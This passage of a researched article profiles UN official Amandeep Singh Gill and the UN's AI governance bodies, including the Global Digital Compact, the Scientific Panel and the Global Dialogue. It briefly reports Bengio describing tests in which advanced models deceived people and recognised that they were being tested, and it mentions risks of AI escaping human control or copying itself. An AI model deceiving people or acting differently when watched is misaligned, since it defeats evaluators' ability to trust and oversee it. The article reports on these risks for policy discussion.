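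The UN replied that it wanted engineers, companies and rights groups to take part along with governments. Gill had told DW Akademie in 2023 that maintaining consensus on multistakeholder governance was the most important way to stop the internet from fragmenting, and he had praised ICANN's work. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, was among the engineers' critics. According to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Rejoinder to Open Letter by Tech Leaders*, it considered their fears "misplaced and alarmist" because the Compact was explicitly based on a multistakeholder approach.

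Komaitis's charge is hard to reconcile with what Gill had said about ICANN. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, made a stronger objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. He doubted that Gill wanted to undo the internet's technical arrangements, but told Lynch that the more of this work moves into the UN, the more states will dominate it.

The engineers won several points. In mid-July 2024 ICANN (2024) welcomed the decision not to create a Digital Cooperation Forum, an intergovernmental body it had opposed. The final Compact also recognises the technical community as a distinct group.

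### From envoy to permanent office

On 1 January 2025 the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), headed by Gill at the rank of under-secretary-general. The United Nations' *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill* lists its tasks as guiding the implementation of the Compact, advising UN leaders on technology and coordinating the work of UN agencies. Gill still cannot give those agencies orders, but his office now has a stronger institutional basis because it grew out of an agreement among states as well as a Secretary-General's decision.

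States kept control of the new office's funding. They wanted the office to build on the envoy's existing resources, and the July 2024 draft had required Guterres to submit the office's costs and staffing to the UN's budget committee.

Overlap with older bodies remained a problem. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) found "considerable confusion" about how the Compact fits with existing UN processes, especially the World Summit on the Information Society, which has dealt with internet policy since the early 2000s. Isabel De Sola of ODET replied in June 2025 that the Compact and the summit process were complementary.

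ODET also works directly with governments. In September 2026 it launched a planning tool that helps countries turn a political mandate into a costed national AI strategy, according to the programme of its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026). Lesotho was the first to use the tool, and began with the problem of getting computing power when energy and water are scarce. The tool does a small part of what the advisory body wanted its capacity network to do.

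### The Scientific Panel

The Compact promised a panel and a dialogue but left their design to later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led from January 2025. A July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both bodies to non-military AI, which excluded weapons, the subject Gill had started with. The General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, considered the agreement a substantive step at a time when consensus was hard to reach.

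The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 unpaid members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. The panel reviews existing research and publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can therefore tell governments how serious a risk is but not which rules to adopt.

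More than 2,600 people applied by the 31 October 2025 deadline. ODET, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed the applications, according to the news aggregator Particle, and Guterres and Gill presented the final list on 4 February 2026. It included 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. According to Lennon's *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, Gill told reporters that expertise had come first, with regional and gender balance also considered. On whether such a group could agree, he pointed out that scientists had worked across political divides even during the Cold War.

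Unlike the advisory body, the panel needed the Assembly's approval. The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank.

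American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday. The US had doubts before the Trump administration, since the paper that called new bodies premature dated from Joe Biden's presidency. But that paper allowed for new bodies if states found gaps in the work of existing agencies, whereas in 2026 the US objected to the UN having any role in the field.

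Britain, which voted in favour, urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. This would be an improvement on the advisory body's report, which recorded no dissents.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, its central finding was that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the science that governments would need to write good rules. The panel also warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether it acts by itself or people misuse it, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The panel was much more direct than the advisory body had been two years earlier.

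Gill's office helped assemble the panel but does not run it alone, because states gave the secretariat work to a group of UN agencies.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Gill spoke there in support of a global conversation "grounded in evidence". Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, described tests in which advanced models had deceived people and recognised that they were being tested.

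The most concrete results were initiatives that Guterres announced himself. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a Global Fund for AI, a network for building AI capacity, a project on environmental transparency and an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under the pledge, companies would test systems for child safety before children could use them, with independent oversight, and systems would connect children in distress with a person. The fund and the network revive two recommendations that states had weakened in 2024. But Guterres cannot make governments pay into the fund or companies keep the pledge.

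The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Between meetings, ODET gives members of the two bodies a chance to speak publicly. Gill, panel member Sonia Livingstone and Dialogue co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador opened its September 2026 event.

### Guterres's deadline and his successor

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council to use the panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation and said companies must be accountable too, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)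 reported.

States did not authorize either body to negotiate rules. The panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is a place for discussion, so a framework with real oversight would probably need a new mandate. The Assembly could grant one over American objections, but most of the leading AI companies are American, and oversight without their government's help would be weak.

Guterres will leave office before the deadline, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. A successor needs nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, received 11 favourable votes, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates received eight, and one permanent member opposed her. ABC News' *UN still hasn't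 agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the UN had not indicated what would happen if the deadlock lasted into January, though some diplomats speculated that an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker.

The UN has not announced whether Gill will stay. Guterres appointed him, and a new Secretary-General could choose someone else to run ODET.

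## What Gill has said about the risks of AI

Gill made his best-known remark on AI risk in November 2017, after the first formal session of the weapons talks. He told the press, "The robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." Campaigners had just launched *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones, at an event alongside the session, and it spread quickly online.

He explained his thinking the following August in The Verge's *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018). He said it was a bad idea to make policy out of fear, but also to be "cavalier about the risk". He thought images of the Terminator distracted from a more useful concern, the loss of human control, meaning that people can no longer supervise a system in practice. This could happen without a hostile machine if someone hacked a driverless car or poisoned its training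 data, or if commanders lost control of a weapon that then hit their own side or started hostilities by accident. Asked about a ban, Gill said that as chair he had no view on which option states should choose.

Gill was blunter in a 2019 article of his own, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. He wrote that the prospect of losing human control could eventually set AI weapons apart from all earlier ones, and that their effects on international security could be as significant as those of nuclear weapons, "if not more so". He still thought it unlikely that armies of robots would be fighting wars within two decades. The warning is compatible with his reassurance in 2017, since he doubted that machines would seize power but feared they could help start wars nobody intended.

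### The risks he stresses as envoy

When Gill became envoy in 2022, his work widened from weapons to digital technology in general. He told the Carnegie Council in February 2023 that military issues were no longer part of his remit, and the risks he named were mostly social and economic. In mid-2023 he told Fox News that "rushed deployment" concerned him most. He said that if developers use biased or incomplete data, AI can distort decisions about prisoners or patients. He also said public institutions were "way behind" in understanding such effects.

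That September, Peltz asked Gill what kept him up at night. Gill said he worried that people would be deluded about what AI can do, a concern close to the 2018 guiding principle against describing machines as people. He also worried that a few people would gain too much wealth and power. They might mean well, he said, but democracy needs diversity and competition. He still called himself "overall very optimistic".

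Gill came to speak regularly about the concentration of power. In a keynote to a Seattle University conference on 15 May 2026, he described an immense concentration of technological power and wealth in a few zip codes, mostly in the US. GeekWire (2026) contrasted this with Africa, where researchers and developers have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, for training models on local-language data.

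Poorer countries could lose jobs as well. Shortly before India hosted an AI summit in February 2026, Gill warned in NDTV's *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic* that Indian software and call-centre workers were especially exposed. He said software companies already needed 20 to 40 percent less human work for coding, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were handling customer calls in an increasingly human-like way.

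Gill is also concerned about who is excluded from writing the rules. In BMZ Digital's *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill*, an interview for the German development ministry, he said that international discussions had often left out the views of poorer countries, and that national rules did not fit together well. After the Delhi summit, he admitted that holding so many discussions at once leads to fragmentation, according to Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that Gill presented the Global Dialogue, another forum the UN was about to add, as a "dialogue of dialogues" that would connect the existing ones. It cannot make the other forums coordinate, so whether it reduces fragmentation will depend on them.

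Gill was most direct about children. When the Carnegie Council interviewers asked whether the world was doing enough to protect them online, he replied, "The blunt answer is no." He mentioned sexual exploitation, lost sleep, poor self-image and damage to mental health. Platforms said they checked users' ages, yet children under 13 still got in, and he wanted the companies that profit from them to spend more on protection. In 2023 he was talking mainly about social media, but by February 2026 he listed harm to children's well-being among the risks of AI itself, in an interview with the Indian news agency ANI that appeared in New Kerala's *UN Envoy*.

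### Shared data for health and farming

Gill thinks a policy that deals only with misuse would miss much of what AI could do for poorer countries. His main proposal, set out in the Carnegie Council interview, is for "data commons" in health, education, agriculture and the green transition. Countries would pool high-quality datasets and computing infrastructure, and train people to use them. Researchers might then develop crops that can withstand climate change, much as international science supported the green revolution in farming after the Second World War.

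Gill made people the focus of the plan, citing an estimate that work on the UN's development goals needed 3.5 million more data scientists. He also wanted the infrastructure to be cheap and spread out, so that countries would not have to send their data to a few distant centres. Pooling medical records would still be especially difficult, because patients and governments would have to trust whoever ran the pool. The advisory body later proposed data trusts, which were one way to deal with this, but states reduced its data framework to a working group.

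By 2026 Gill was also recommending smaller models. He told ANI that the most relevant models had 50 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. He said local-language data was a good place for countries to start. He also cited Guterres's plan for a fund of up to $3 billion for the 80 or 90 countries most at risk of being left behind. "There's no need to develop the same model fifty times," he told NDTV. Pooling development could also save energy.

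### Extinction, frontier models and red lines

NDTV also asked Gill about machines taking over, and he answered much as he had in 2017. "I hope not," he said, and added that humans should always be masters of technology. He was more worried that people would lose touch with one another and with themselves, and would be distracted from problems such as climate change. Neither this interview nor those with Peltz and TIME deals with human extinction. In Telecom Live's *Global AI race should not create a risk to humanity*, he warned against a "race to the bottom" that overlooks risks to humanity, which could cover many kinds of harm.

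He sounded more worried in the Seattle speech three months later. According to GeekWire, he called AI a "relatively minor risk" for now but said it could soon get past cybersecurity defences, speed up armed conflict and destroy people's shared sense of what is true. He thought 2026 was especially important because AI was moving towards systems that do real-world tasks autonomously. He cited Mythos as an example of why governance must be international. The AI company Anthropic had kept this frontier model from broad release because of cybersecurity concerns.

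In Seattle, Gill also returned to the military dangers he had set aside as envoy, warning of "escalation ladders that we cannot control". This is still a fear of governments losing control of a crisis, which differs from a fear of AI systems escaping their developers' control.

In 2018, Gill declined to take a side on autonomous weapons. He has since said they "should be avoided", when NDTV asked him whether machines should decide who lives or dies in battle. He cited Guterres's call for a ban but did not quite endorse it.

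In 2025 more than 200 former heads of state, scientists and others called for an international agreement on red lines for AI, or things it should never do, such as impersonate a human being or copy itself, according to The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*. Gill told NDTV that the world was not ready for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that specific uses might need legal limits sooner.

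Gill does not discuss a pause in AI development in any of these interviews. His closest comment is in his 2019 article, where he wrote that the forces bringing AI into security work were "simply too powerful to be rolled back". This suggests he would doubt a pause could hold, but he was writing about armed forces, years before companies built today's models.

People who fear a catastrophe would say Gill underrates the risk. At the Delhi summit the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was not replying to Gill, warned of AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage", NDTV reported. Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them, according to Fortune (2026). On this view, competition alone could lead companies to build systems that nobody can supervise.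 That is close to the loss of control Gill described in 2018, so he does not answer it by saying that robots won't take over.

Emphasis also differs within the UN. The Scientific Panel warned of catastrophic harm less than two months after Gill had called the present risk minor. Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in July by saying that this may be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist, The Stack reported. Gill said there that AI is too consequential for a few to shape, according to the UN's regional information centre.

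He had earlier praised the Delhi summit for widening attention "from extreme risk to impact". *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the campaign group Global Partners Digital, was more pessimistic and warned after the summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void". Gill's emphasis makes sense for an official who needs the support of poorer countries, many of which care most about access and jobs. But if AI could soon become a systemic risk, as he says, governments that need years to agree on rules would have to start while the risk still looks minor.

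### The case for the UN, and Wallach's objection

Gill argues for governing AI through the UN mainly because it has universal membership, human rights treaties and development goals for 2030 that all its members share. Universal membership is the strongest argument, because a smaller group of countries could also write human rights or development goals into its rules.

Gill has acknowledged that the UN is slow. "If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy," he told Swissinfo in 2022. In the Carnegie Council interview, he attributed this to the equality of states, since countries that understand a technology well must wait for those that don't. He called it a "tradeoff that we must embrace". He also pointed out that foreign ministries lead UN negotiations and may not consult the ministries that know the subject.

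Wallach, his interviewer, thought a long search for consensus could do too much harm. He argued that companies deploy new technologies quickly, and that these then become so entrenched that reform is almost impossible. He added that many of the companies are more powerful than all but a few states, and that few states understand the technology at all. If he is right, the companies will decide how AI is governed while the search for consensus continues.

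Gill agreed that "time is of the essence" and proposed beginning with principles: "you get what you can and then you build on top of that". A treaty takes longer, and may end up so diluted that it means little. As evidence that principles work, he cited a review by the IEEE, an engineers' association, which found that militaries were referring to the 2018 principles. He conceded that nobody could check whether militaries were following them, apart from the legal reviews of new weapons that some countries carry out. He said people would "get tired of principles" if nobody put them into practice.

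The weapons talks have so far supported Wallach's objection. Eight years after the principles, states have agreed only to work on an instrument whose legal status they left open. The UN has moved faster on civilian AI, with the Scientific Panel issuing its first report less than three years after the advisory body's first meeting. In his July 2024 interview with TIME, Gill compared such regular assessments to "software reboots" that keep governments' understanding up to date. The assessments may help governments learn faster, but that addresses only part of Wallach's concern, and they do not stop companies from deploying AI systems.

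In Seattle, Gill acknowledged that the UN has limited resources, but said the alternative was to leave AI to market forces and geopolitical competition. His answer leaves out national and regional law, including the European Union's binding rules, which he had mentioned to NDTV. He also told the Seattle audience that how to regulate AI is a "sovereign decision" for each country. This gives the UN the fairly modest job of helping countries learn from one another and coordinate, but the United States rejects even that.

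### Lessons from nuclear history

Gill's favourite example of cooperation between rivals is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In a note to his 2019 article, he cited the political scientist Joseph Nye's account of how the idea leaked to the Soviet Union in an informal dialogue. Gill told the Carnegie Council that the leak was deliberate, because safer Soviet weapons benefited everyone. He thinks countries could also gain from telling one another about failed approaches and mishaps with AI. In 2019 he also suggested that rivals could pool data and insights from their algorithms, or leave them with a trusted third party.

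The comparison works best for methods that, like a lock, make a system safer without making it more powerful. But research into why an AI system fails may also help a rival build a better one. Gill recognises part of this problem, since he noted that companies and armed forces both keep their data and algorithms secret.

A second lesson is to act early. Gill told TIME that the United States and the Soviet Union missed a chance to prevent an arms race at talks in London in the mid-1950s. They took emergency measures only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war. He wanted countries to form "habits of working together" on AI before a similar scare, and saw a limited opportunity to do so because the United States and China had supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI. The American vote against the Scientific Panel in 2026 suggests that this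 opportunity has since shrunk, at least at the UN.

Gill does not think nuclear arms control can simply be copied for AI. He wrote in 2019 that negotiators are used to counting tanks and missiles, whereas AI spreads through many kinds of weapons and changes about every six months. Training data and algorithms are hard to verify, and much of the expertise belongs to private companies that take no part in disarmament forums.

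Critics of nuclear comparisons make similar points. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that AI and nuclear technology are too different for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to work for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These objections apply more to Guterres, who proposed such an agency, than to Gill, who mostly draws on the informal contacts between Cold War rivals. But those rivals also signed binding treaties, and Gill accepted in his 2019 article that military AI would eventually need binding rules.
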